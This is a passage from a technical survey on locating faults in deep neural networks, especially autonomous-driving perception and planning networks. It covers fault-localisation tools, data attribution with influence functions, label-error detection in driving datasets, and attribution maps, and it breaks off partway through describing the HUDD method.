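The tools were at least consistent. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT gave the same results in 20 repeated runs, and Neuralint has no random element. DeepFD accounts for randomness by training each network 20 times, which explains why it was the slowest. The running times do not include the manual work of preparing each program for the tool.

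The messages varied in usefulness. DeepFD names a type of setting but doesn't suggest a better value or, for activation functions, identify the layer to change. Neuralint explains its findings, for example that initial weights should not all be equal. Some DeepDiagnosis messages recommend a specific change, while others report only a numerical error in a layer. UMLAUT advised adding softmax, a function that turns a network's final outputs into probabilities, in 20 of the 22 cases, and DeepDiagnosis in 15. In about 70% of these cases, the network already had it. Humbatova and colleagues removed this misleading advice before scoring, so the precision figures are higher than they would otherwise have been.

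### Why there may be no single faulty setting

Mutation-based localisation tests a suspected fault more directly, by altering the program in many ways and comparing the results. In ordinary software, each altered version only requires rerunning the tests, but changing a training setting requires retraining the network. Trying three alternative values for each of 15 settings, with ten training runs per version to allow for chance, would take 450 runs. Altering the trained network is much faster, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* that such alterations do not imitate the mistakes developers make.

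Humbatova and colleagues used a similar search to look for other repairs. Starting from each faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained each version ten times and continued from the five best versions, for up to 48 hours. In 18 of the 22 cases, they found alternatives that worked at least as well as the known repair. On average, they found 69 alternatives for a planted fault and 28 for a real one.

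A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each training step removes a fraction *ηc* of the remaining error, where *η* is the learning rate and *c* depends on the problem. After *T* steps, the share of the error that remains is

(1 − *ηc*)^*T* ≈ *e*^(−*ηcT*)

With *ηc* = 0.01 and 100 steps, 37% of the error remains. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps reduces this to about 13%, so the success of either repair cannot show whether the learning rate was too low or the training too short.

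The known repair may not be a good one. For one program from Stack Overflow, changing the optimiser and learning rate as recommended raised accuracy from 28% to 35%. Kim and colleagues found that a random search through the settings reached 57% on average.

When Humbatova and colleagues accepted any of the alternative repairs as a right answer, DeepFD's recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61 and Neuralint's from 0.22 to 0.39. UMLAUT reached 0.25 and DeepDiagnosis 0.20. The abstract gives DeepFD's precision under this scoring as 0.41, but the results for individual programs average 0.37. Accepting alternatives is fairer to the tools, but it also makes a guess more likely to count as right. One fault in the digit network had 291 alternative repairs, and the researchers scored each tool against the repair that best matched its answer.

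### Language models

Kim and colleagues added GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, to the comparison. They gave it each program with a short description of the task and asked for a list of possible faults. GPT-4 took about 15 seconds and had a recall of 1.00 on planted faults and 0.62 on real ones. Its overall recall of 0.84 and precision of 0.39 beat the strategy of always naming five types. With alternative repairs, its recall was 0.91.

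GPT-4 made 6.5 suggestions per program on average, many of them general advice, so a developer would still have to decide which to try. Its answers also varied between runs, especially for real faults. GPT-4 may have been trained on the programs with real faults and their solutions, because both were on Stack Overflow. Kim and colleagues think the planted faults avoid this problem, but the networks perform standard tutorial tasks, so GPT-4 may have noticed where the settings differed from familiar ones.

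In a separate repair test, three GPT models suggested new settings without being told what was wrong. They improved 28 of 30 faulty networks, compared with 17 for random search and 10 for AutoTrainer. All seven faulty versions of the news network ended at 81% accuracy, whichever fault the researchers had planted. This suggests that the models chose good settings for the task instead of diagnosing each fault, which may be enough for a developer who only needs a working network.

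### How far this applies to driving networks

The benchmark used in these comparisons includes a network that steers a car in Udacity's driving simulator. The network has two planted faults, a wrong loss function and a wrong optimiser. The researchers dropped it from both tests because DeepDiagnosis could not run on it and a single repair experiment took more than 48 hours. The comparisons therefore give no accuracy figure for a driving network.

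The usual test networks are much smaller than those in cars. Half of the 30 Stack Overflow networks in the DeepLocalize test have fewer than 1,000 weights, compared with about 5.8 million in OpenPilot's network. A few test networks are large, including one from GitHub with 110 million weights, but most perform a single simple task. Kim and colleagues describe many of the real programs in existing benchmarks as toy examples. A production perception network has to report the position, size and class of many objects at once, and its loss function usually combines several measures of error. UMLAUT supports only networks that sort inputs into classes, so it could not check even the Udacity network, which outputs a steering angle. DeepFD's 20 training runs would take 20 weeks on a network that needs a week to train.

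Another difference is that most of these tools look for training that has visibly gone wrong, as in the XOR network, and the benchmark leaves out planted faults that barely lowered accuracy. A perception network can train normally and still miss a rare kind of pedestrian. Suppose one labelled pedestrian in 1,000 is half hidden and the loss function counts all pedestrians equally. Missing every half-hidden one would hardly affect the average loss, so the training run would look normal. A developer might correct this by giving such cases more weight in the loss function, but nothing in the training run would show that the weighting needed changing.

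If annotators had left the half-hidden pedestrians unlabelled, the loss would fall as the network learned to ignore them. The comparisons do not test this kind of fault because the researchers excluded faults planted in the training data.

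## Tracing a failure to training examples

When annotators have left half-hidden pedestrians unlabelled, the fault is in the training data. Data attribution is a way to find such faults by identifying the training examples that would have changed an output if developers had removed or corrected them. For a missed pedestrian, the output could be the detector's score for her, and the result would be a list of training images to inspect.

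### Leave-one-out retraining

The reference method is leave-one-out retraining. Developers train the network on all *n* examples, train it again without example *i*, and compare the results:

effect of removing example *i* = *f*(*θ*₋ᵢ) − *f*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights after training on all the examples, *θ*₋ᵢ for the weights after training without example *i*, and *f* for the output in question, such as the pedestrian's score.

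Ranking every example this way takes one extra training run per example, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as typically infeasible. At one hour per run, it would take almost 24 years for the 208,413 driving demonstrations that Xu, Guo and colleagues scored in *PAD* (2026). Some methods instead train networks on many samples of the data and estimate each example's effect from the differences between the networks. According to *TRAK* (2023), these methods are more accurate than those that use less computation, but they need thousands or tens of thousands of trained models.

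Leave-one-out retraining also shares a weakness with correcting one module at a time. If 500 images trained the detector to ignore half-hidden pedestrians, deleting one leaves 499, and the pedestrian's score will hardly change. The score can vary more than that between two training runs on identical data.

### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied them to machine learning. They require no retraining. The method calculates how the output would respond if one example counted very slightly less in training, then extends that trend in a straight line to complete removal:

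*f*(*θ*₋ᵢ) − *f*(*θ*) ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*ᵢ, *θ*)

- ∇ℓ(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) is the gradient of the training loss on example *z*ᵢ, which measures how that loss responds to a small change in each weight.
- ∇*f*(*θ*) is the same kind of gradient for the output in question, and ᵀ turns it into a row so that the product is a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

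Suppose a model has a single weight *θ*, which is also its prediction, and learns from the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 9 with the loss ½(*θ* − *x*)². Training gives the mean, 3. Retraining without the 9 gives 1. For the influence estimate, ∇*f* is 1, *H* is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 3 − 9 = −6. The estimated change is therefore ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a prediction of 1.5, compared with 1 from retraining.

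The estimate is too small because each remaining number counts for more once the 9 is removed. The true change is −6/3, while the estimated change is −6/4. With 1,000 numbers instead of four, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

Developers can estimate the effect of correcting a label from the gradient for the wrong label minus the gradient for the right one. If the 9 should have been a 1, the estimated change in the prediction is ¼ × (−6 − 2) = −2. This gives a prediction of 1, which is exactly right in this simple case.

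The formula is much harder to apply to a neural network. *H* has an entry for every pair of weights, about 34 trillion for OpenPilot's network. *TRAK* and similar methods therefore compress the gradients with random projections and use a simpler substitute for *H*. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in modern deep learning.

### Following the training run

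TracIn avoids that assumption by following the training run itself. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) gives its score for a training example *z* as

TracIn(*z*) = Σⱼ *η*ⱼ ∇*f*(*θ*ⱼ) · ∇ℓ(*θ*ⱼ, *z*)

The sum covers every training step *j* that used *z*. The weights at that step are *θ*ⱼ, the learning rate is *η*ⱼ, and the dot means multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means that training on *z* lowered *f*, and a negative score means it raised *f*.

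In the example with four numbers, suppose the prediction is 3, the learning rate is 0.1 and the next step uses only the 9. That step contributes 0.1 × 1 × (3 − 9) = −0.6, and the prediction rises by 0.6, to 3.6.

TracIn does not account for how later steps change an example's effect. If the next step uses a 1, the prediction falls from 3.6 to 3.34. Without the step on the 9, it would have fallen from 3 to 2.8, so the 9's effect has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.54. A related method, SGD-influence, multiplies the effect by (*I* − *η*ₜ*H*ₜ) for each later step *t*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *H*ₜ is the Hessian at that step. Here the multiplier is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, which gives the correct effect of 0.54.

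Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates against actual reruns of training. For each rerun, they left an example out of one update and kept everything else the same. This is a narrower test than removing the example from the whole of training. They found three sources of error:

- The formula may not match the real training procedure. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern networks with AdamW, an optimiser that also uses running averages of past gradients.
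- The straight-line approximation adds a small error at every step. The total grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training.
- Rounding and other hardware effects add a little noise, which no attribution method can remove.

The researchers derived a new formula to match AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

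| Network | Standard formula, high learning rate | AdamW formula, high learning rate | Standard formula, low learning rate | AdamW formula, low learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit network | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional digit network | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B (text) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case for the four networks tested, none of which drives a car. At the highest learning rates, however, its ranking for three of them was only weakly related to the true ranking. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict the size of the error without retraining. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so developers may be able to tell which scores to distrust.

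### From single outputs to whole drives

A crash is also difficult to trace to training examples because it follows from a sequence of actions in a closed loop, so there may be no single output to explain. A planner that imitates human drivers closely on average can still crash, so tracing its imitation error to training examples may not explain the crash.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, solve this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. They run the trained robot many times and give each run a result *R* of 1 for success and −1 for failure. An ordinary influence function then estimates how much each action in a demonstration raised or lowered the probability of each action the robot took. The influence of a demonstration is the average over all runs of

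(*R*/*L*) × (sum of its influences on the actions in the run)

where *L* is the number of actions in a run. Suppose a demonstration's influences add up to 1 in a successful run and 4 in a failed run, each with ten actions. Its score is (1 − 4)/(2 × 10) = −0.15, which makes it a candidate for removal. The formula blames every action in a failed run equally, including harmless ones, and relies on averaging over many runs to cancel the mistakes. The rankings became stable after 25 to 100 runs, depending on the task.

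Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on six robot-arm tasks, none of which involves driving. Three are simulated, with 300 demonstrations each, and three use a real arm, with 120 to 160. They retrained the robot after each selection of demonstrations, so they measured real effects. They compared CUPID with random selection and with three other methods, which favour predictable and varied demonstrations or those that resemble successful runs.

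The tasks on a real robot come closest to fault localisation. In one, the robot had to move a bin under a shelf, and two thirds of the demonstrations showed it sliding the bin. The researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the robot failed every time. After CUPID selected the training data, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 attempts. In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and data selection raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. In the demonstrations, a white background coincided with pulling the book out horizontally, which made any book stacked on top fall. CUPID traced the failures to those demonstrations, while a method that compared successful and failed runs attributed them to the stacked book.

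The researchers had built both imbalances into the data, so they knew what a good method should find. In one of the simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse, so the lowest-ranked example in a dataset is not necessarily a bad one.

*IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to small neural controllers and averages three scores. The first traces violations of a safety limit instead of ordinary prediction errors. The second gives more weight to the early moments of a run, because early mistakes can grow. SpectAcle, by contrast, did better when it emphasised late moments. The third multiplies each moment's influence by how much a small disturbance at the start could have grown by then. This score needs a model of how the controlled system responds, which would be hard to supply for a car in traffic.

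None of the paper's six tests involves driving, though it mentions self-driving cars as an application. Li and colleagues trained each controller on 100 demonstrations, made 5% to 20% of them faulty, and measured how well the scores separated faulty demonstrations from sound ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty demonstration ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over three training runs with 10% faulty demonstrations.

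| Task | Random scores | Standard influence function | IF-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Flying a quadrotor | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Heating a building | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Running a chemical reactor | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

IF-CPS usually beat the standard influence function, but that was a weak baseline, scoring below 0.5 (worse than guessing) in 11 of the 24 combinations of task and fault rate. IF-CPS was also unstable. Its quadrotor score of 0.67 has a standard deviation of 0.47, as two perfect runs and one completely reversed ranking would produce. The paper reports 18 wins, two ties and four losses against the standard method, but the averages in its results table give 20, three and one.

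### Attribution in driving systems

Xu and colleagues say that valuing individual demonstrations is underexplored in driving, and attribution studies of driving detectors and trajectory predictors also seem scarce. The largest test on driving is of PAD, their method for end-to-end planners, which uses a simplified influence function to score synthetic demonstrations that developers could add to a set of real ones. They tested it with three camera-based planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths out of 100. The score combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and comfort, and human drivers get 90.3.

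To check the scores, the researchers divided the demonstrations into five equal groups of nearly 42,000. They retrained a planner called DiffusionDrive, leaving out one group each time, and compared each retrained version with one trained on the full set, which scored 84.31.

| Group removed | Change in driving score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-valued fifth | +0.70 | 0.24 to 1.16 |
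| Second fifth | +1.41 | 0.97 to 1.85 |
| Middle fifth | −0.05 | −0.52 to 0.42 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.40 | −0.86 to 0.07 |
| Highest-valued fifth | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 |

The order is nearly what the scores predicted, with a rank correlation of −0.90, but there are only five groups. The main text gives a *p*-value of 0.037, which is an approximation; the exact two-sided value in the supplement is 0.083. The test also supports only the ranking of large groups, not of single demonstrations.

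Removing the top group mainly reduced comfort. The score for smooth driving fell by 14.95 points, while the score for avoiding collisions fell by only 0.15. A high value in PAD is therefore weak evidence that a demonstration prevents crashes.

PAD's formula also makes it unsuitable for tracing failures. It gives each test scene a positive weight if the planner drove better than average there and a negative weight if it drove worse. It then multiplies this weight by an estimate of how much a demonstration helps the planner imitate the reference path. If a demonstration would help only in a scene where the planner now crashes, the negative weight lowers the demonstration's value. Developers investigating that crash would want the unweighted estimate for that scene.

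The demonstrations' rankings for the three planners were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.11. Their top quarters had an overlap of about 0.15 (shared demonstrations divided by all those on either list), compared with 0.14 for two random quarters. Xu and colleagues conclude that a demonstration's value depends on the planner that learns from it. Noisy scores would produce the same disagreement, and training one planner on the demonstrations selected for another would help distinguish the two explanations.

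The scores seem useful. Adding the top quarter of demonstrations to the real data raised DiffusionDrive's score from 84.8 to 88.3, while adding a random quarter raised it only to 85.7. The other two planners also did better with their selected quarter than with the full set. So there may be no list of bad driving examples that applies to every network, and developers who change the architecture would have to repeat the analysis.

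In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) obtained exact answers by studying a much simpler driver. Their agent learned to drive a 232-metre loop in CARLA by trial and error, with some help from a rule-based teacher. It uses a table instead of a neural network. The table stores the value of nine possible actions in each situation, which is described by seven coarse features, such as speed and distance to the route. The researchers could therefore replay the training log with selected experiences removed and calculate exactly how the table would have changed.

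The researchers removed what they call bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane. The original agent completed the loop from 33 of 40 starting positions. The altered agent, without the bad experiences from the last 1,200 training episodes, never completed it. The researchers then examined 47 decisions made shortly before an altered agent failed. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a few bad experiences, often just one, made the original agent choose the altered agent's action. In one case, the original agent braked and steered left because, in training episode 435, driving straight in the same situation had taken it off the road.

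The study traces good decisions to past mistakes, rather than failures to bad data. Replaying a fixed log also differs from retraining, because a retrained agent would go on to have different experiences. The precision does not carry over to neural networks, because a training example can change every weight in a network, whereas removing an experience from a table directly changes only one entry.

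### Wrong labels in driving datasets

Developers can look for wrong labels before a failure occurs. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had crowd workers recheck the 896 pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes. The workers found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 whose boxes were badly placed, not counting very small figures and areas that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled.

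A larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026), rechecked four datasets, including all of KITTI's training images and Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. By its broader definition, which includes small objects and KITTI's ignored areas, KITTI had 22,710 missing labels, 7,167 misplaced boxes and 1,026 wrong classes. Cityscapes had 5,249 missing labels, 2,385 misplaced boxes and 85 wrong classes. The most common label error is therefore a missing label, often because the object was small, partly hidden or in a crowd.

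Detectors appear to learn these omissions. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 78.5% against those labels and 27.3% against the corrected ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. The corrected images contain more small objects, which are hard for any detector, but that alone would not explain why Grounding DINO improved.

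Most automatic methods for finding label errors look for disagreement between a trained detector and the labels. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) calculate the training loss for each predicted or labelled box and flag the boxes with the highest loss. They tested the method on BDD100k, a driving dataset, by planting equal numbers of four kinds of error: missing labels, wrong classes, shifted boxes and labels on empty background. It beat every simpler method they compared it with, including one that ranks boxes by the detector's confidence.

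The order was reversed when the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues compared the methods on real errors that their annotators had found. The table shows each method's best F1 score in per cent. ObjectLab and MetaDetect also compare predictions with labels.

| Method | Cityscapes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 34.2 | 59.3 |
| ObjectLab | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| MetaDetect | 28.1 | 24.3 |
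| Loss inspection | 26.0 | 22.9 |

The winning method finds detections that match no label and ranks them by confidence. Part of its lead over loss inspection may come from the detector, because loss inspection had to use a different one. The mix of errors also matters, because ranking by confidence cannot easily find labels on empty background, and these made up a quarter of the planted errors. But about 70% of the real errors in both datasets were missing labels, and a confident detection is a good clue to those.

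Detectors miss some label errors because they can reveal only the objects they detect. In the 2025 study, one detector found 186 of 330 label errors and another found 260. Under broader definitions of an error, up to 66% went unnoticed. Low-effort corrections can also add errors. When the workers answered only one simple question about each box, they introduced several hundred, and low-quality checks added more errors than they removed.

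These studies found real faults in driving data, but they did not link any particular label to a particular missed pedestrian. To establish such a link, developers would have to correct the labels, retrain the detector and run it again on the image of that pedestrian.

### Why planted label errors are easier to find

Influence functions can also help find wrong labels. A self-influence score estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if that example were missing from training. The score is high for an isolated mistake, because nothing else in the data supports the wrong label. The 2017 study of influence functions flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) describes a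 similar test on handwritten digits, with random labels on 10% of the examples. Checking the 20% with the highest scores found more than 80% of the wrong labels, whereas a random check of the same size would find about 20%.

Searching for label errors by high loss suits random errors because most similar examples still have the right label, but human mistakes tend to follow a pattern. Suppose a training set shows 1,000 half-hidden pedestrians. If 50 of them lack labels at random, the detector still learns to find such people from the other 950, and the 50 omissions produce high loss. If annotators skipped 950 of them, the detector learns to ignore half-hidden people. The omissions then produce low loss and the 50 correct labels produce high loss, so the search would flag the correct labels instead of the errors.

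Lidar measurement can also introduce systematic errors into training labels. A lidar scans a moving vehicle over a short period, so different parts of the scan show the vehicle in different places. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that this misplaced boxes by up to 2.5 metres in the datasets it examined, mostly around fast-moving objects. A network trained on such boxes could learn the same displacement, and testing would not reveal it if the test labels had the same error.

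A planted error also has a known location, whereas a natural failure may not be traceable to a small set of examples. The missed pedestrian's score may depend slightly on thousands of images, some of them correctly labelled. Removing the highest-ranked images and retraining can show that they contributed, but the detector may improve for another reason, just as a repair can work by changing weights that were never faulty. Retraining without the same number of randomly chosen images would be a useful comparison.

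### Examples that nobody collected

Attribution methods can score only the examples that developers already have. If a detector misses a deer because its training set contains no deer, deleting other images will probably not make it detect one. The method will still rank the existing images, and the top ones might be correctly labelled pictures of empty roads at dusk. Removing them could make the detector worse.

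Influence functions can also estimate the benefit of adding an example, with the sign of the formula reversed. CUPID uses this to choose new demonstrations, and PAD uses it to choose synthetic ones. But the calculation requires the example's gradient, so someone must first record or generate the example and label it.

Driving teams therefore search large stores of recordings for scenes like those their systems handled badly. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, started with about 2,000 clips and added 1,400 from a labelled set of 10,000. Its developers first looked for rare manoeuvres such as lane changes. After initial training, they chose clips that resembled failed or low-scoring scenes, including turns and fast driving on straight roads. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) sorts recordings into groups such as motorways and busy junctions.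 It uses trial training runs to estimate how much the planner would gain from more clips of each kind, then adds clips step by step.

An improvement after adding such clips does not prove that their absence caused the failure, because extra examples can also outweigh wrong labels left in the data. If the store also contains no deer, neither search can find any. Someone would have to suspect the gap, perhaps after grouping the images on which the detector fails, and then record or simulate the missing scenes.

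## Locating the cause in the input: attribution maps and groups of failing images

Data attribution searches the training images for the cause of a failure. Other methods examine the images on which the network failed, to find which part of an image led to the error or what the failing images have in common. These methods suit end-to-end networks, which have no separate module outputs to correct. Guan and colleagues point out that even when such a network has recognisable stages, joint training can make it unclear which component is responsible for the result.

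### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or heatmap, scores each part of an image by how much it influenced the network's output. Some methods, such as the layer-wise relevance propagation that NP-SBFL uses, calculate the scores by working backwards through the network. Others only need to run the network, covering parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. RISE, for example, covers many random combinations of regions and gives high scores to regions that tend to preserve the output when visible.

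If a car brakes on a clear road and the attribution map highlights a red truck, the developer has a useful lead. A missed pedestrian is harder to diagnose, because the map shows what influenced the network's output, and her pixels may have had no influence. The map might highlight lane markings instead, and only a developer who already knew she was there would notice the omission. If the developer covered her in the image and the plan stayed the same, that would confirm that she had not affected the plan. It would not show whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her and planned badly.

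### Six cameras and one planned path

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, adapted attribution maps to three end-to-end planners: UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD. Each takes images from six cameras around the car and plans a path for the next few seconds. The method divides the images into small patches and looks for the patches that matter most to the path. It scores a set of patches *S* by

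*F*(*S*) = −*λ*₁ × (change in the path if only *S* is visible) + *λ*₂ × (change in the path if *S* is hidden)

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1. If the path moves by 1 metre when only the car ahead is visible and by 4 metres when that car is hidden, its patches score 3. A patch of sky might score −6, because the planner needs far more than the sky and does not miss it.

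Testing every set of patches would take too long, so the method builds the set by adding, at each step, whatever raises the score most. It first ranks groups of neighbouring patches across all six images, then ranks the patches within each group. This still took about 3 minutes per sample for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD, far too slow to use in a moving car.

The researchers then summarised each map with three statistics, on the theory that a planner is less reliable when it depends on very little of what it sees:

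- Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each pixel's share of the total attribution. It is low when a few pixels receive most of the attribution.
- Spatial variance, which measures how widely the attribution spreads within each image.
- The Gini coefficient across cameras, which is 0 if all six receive equal attribution and 5/6 if one receives all of it.

They tested whether these statistics could predict errors on the validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the planned path would lead to a collision (random guessing would score 0.5).

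| Predictor | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.721 | 0.691 | 0.606 |
| Spatial variance | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| All three statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Number and layout of objects | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |

The statistics carry information that a simple description of the scene does not. The prediction also worked on scenes not used to fit it, with AUROCs of 0.763 to 0.782. The statistics correlated more weakly with the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. When the researchers flagged the riskiest-looking 10% of unseen samples, they caught 40% to 42% of the samples with the largest path errors, compared with 10% for random flagging.

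All of this was open-loop, meaning the planners never drove the paths they planned. A path far from the human one is therefore not always a mistake, since it may be equally safe.

The maps are only approximate. To check them, Yang and colleagues revealed the patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the original path returned. On UniAD their method scored 0.776, compared with 0.735 for RISE and 0.876 for EAGLE, a slower, more thorough search. The paper describes its maps as far better than RISE's and only slightly worse than EAGLE's on every planner and measure, but this score is closer to RISE's. Such tests can also mislead, because a mostly covered image looks unlike anything in the training data, and the path may change for that reason rather than because a particular patch is missing.

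### Why predicting an error does not locate its fault

The six-camera study found that certain patterns of attribution accompany bad plans, but it did not establish what causes the patterns. Attribution might be concentrated on one camera because of bad labels, poorly trained weights or a difficult junction. The researchers did not plant any faults or know where the planners' faults were, so they could not measure how well the maps localised faults. The most informative statistic also differed between planners, and for GenAD it changed from spatial variance to the Gini coefficient when the maps came from RISE.

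Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, look for warning signs in the network's internal values instead. Their monitor uses three groups of these values, which represent other road users, the car itself and the map, and learns which patterns tend to appear in the two seconds before a failure such as a collision or a missed red light. On three planners in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, its AUROC was 0.833 to 0.868, compared with 0.715 to 0.810 for the best of the other monitors they tried.

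The group that gives the strongest warning need not contain the fault. When Liang and colleagues trained the monitor on one group at a time for a planner called DriveTransformer, the AUROC was 0.812 for road users, 0.795 for the car and 0.784 for the map, compared with 0.833 for all three together. Each group alone predicts failure almost as well as the full set, probably because information about the same dangerous situation reaches all of them. The researchers do not treat the scores for each group as causal explanations.

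### Locating faults between jointly trained stages

Some end-to-end planners produce readable intermediate results, which can help show which stage failed. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two simulated cases with UniAD. In one, which looks like a perception error, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead. A collision monitor that read UniAD's internal values also missed the danger, because those values contained no information about the bus. In the other, which looks like a planning error, UniAD detected a road user approaching from the side but still planned to drive straight on.

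*Challenger* (2025), which generates videos of aggressive traffic, used a similar division. A manual review of some of the failures of UniAD and another planner, SparseDrive, found two common types. In "misforecasting", the network did not predict that another vehicle would cut in or block the car's path. In "misplanning", the forecasts were reasonably accurate but the plan was still unsafe.

This is a sensible first way to sort failures, but the boundary between stages is less firm than in Apollo because the stages also exchange embeddings. A case of "misplanning" could therefore begin in the forecasting stage even when the readable forecast is right.

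Changing the network's internal values gives stronger evidence. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with three learned driving models. The researchers first trained probes, small models that read the network's prediction of another vehicle's path from its internal values. They then shifted those values to change the prediction. In some trials, they made the network predict that the other vehicle would cross the car's path and checked whether the plan adapted. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan recovered.

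The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third, or 62% overall. Correcting a prediction often restored a more suitable plan. This test is the closest equivalent to DVCA's reruns for a network without separate modules, and it suggests that the predictions influence the plans. However, the counts combine both kinds of trial, and a changed plan is not always a better one. The researchers read the plan with a probe, so the result does not show that the car would have driven differently. As in the repair trials, a change that restores the plan need not be where the fault lies.

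Without such interventions, the correlation between what a network perceives and what it plans can be misleading. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) treats scene conditions such as weather or traffic density as a common cause of both. For example, heavy rain might make pedestrians harder to detect and make the planner slow down, because human drivers in the training data slowed down in rain. Slow driving would then coincide with poor detection without being caused by it. The paper's audit compares plans with a simple physical model of motion, but it calculates that model from the planner's own perception, so an undetected pedestrian would be missing from both the plan and the model.

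*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) found that learned correlations of this kind often affect end-to-end planners. It extracted human-recognisable concepts from a network's internal values, linked them to the scores of possible paths, and manipulated them to see how the chosen path changed. It describes the meaning and interaction of these concepts as a largely open problem.

### AgentMoT: sorting failures by type of decision

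The driving system in *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) has other parts in which to look for a fault. It can plan a path in three ways, called pathways. One goes directly from sensor data to a path, another adds reasoning by a vision-language model, and the third also predicts how the scene will change. A small network called the router chooses between them. An agent can also hand control to a prepared skill, such as passing an obstruction or yielding to an emergency vehicle.

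After a failed training drive, a GPT-6 model examines the car's path, the recorded decisions and the list of traffic violations. It attributes the failure to one of four sources: the path the network generated, the choice of pathway, the agent's decision or the execution of a skill. It separately records events that originated in the scenario. If a skill was at fault, a coding agent changes the skill or the software that runs it, and the researchers review the change.

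The finished system completed 85.45% of the 220 Bench2Drive test routes without losing points, a record for the benchmark. But the paper reports no accuracy for the fault attribution, and none of its ablations removes that step, so readers cannot tell from the driving score how often GPT-6 identified the right source.

Comparing the three pathways on the same route provides some independent evidence. If only one fails, choosing another might have prevented the failure. At least one pathway had failed on 61 of the 139 recorded training routes, and all three had failed at some point on 32 of those 61 (52.5%). The true overlap may be larger, because only 81 of the 139 routes had runs for every pathway.

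A shared failure makes the choice of pathway a less likely explanation, but it does not identify the fault. The three pathways share sensor processing, the layers that generate the path, and the controller, so a fault in any of these could affect all three pathways. The route may also be hard. The researchers counted a pathway as having failed if any of its runs lost points, so some shared failures may be unrelated mistakes on different runs.

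One group of failures occurred because the input lacked a rear-camera image. On five routes where the car had to yield to an emergency vehicle, the average driving score rose from 70 to 100 when the agent could request one. An attribution map of the front image could not have revealed this cause, because it can only rank parts of the input the network received.

### Grouping failing images: HUDD

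A map explains one image at a time, and a test may produce thousands of errors. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, present HUDD, which groups the failing images so that people need to inspect only a few from each group:

1. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate a heatmap for every failing image at each layer of the network. These maps score neurons as well as pixels.
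2. Measure how much each pair of heatmaps differs, by adding up the squared differences between their entries and taking the square root.
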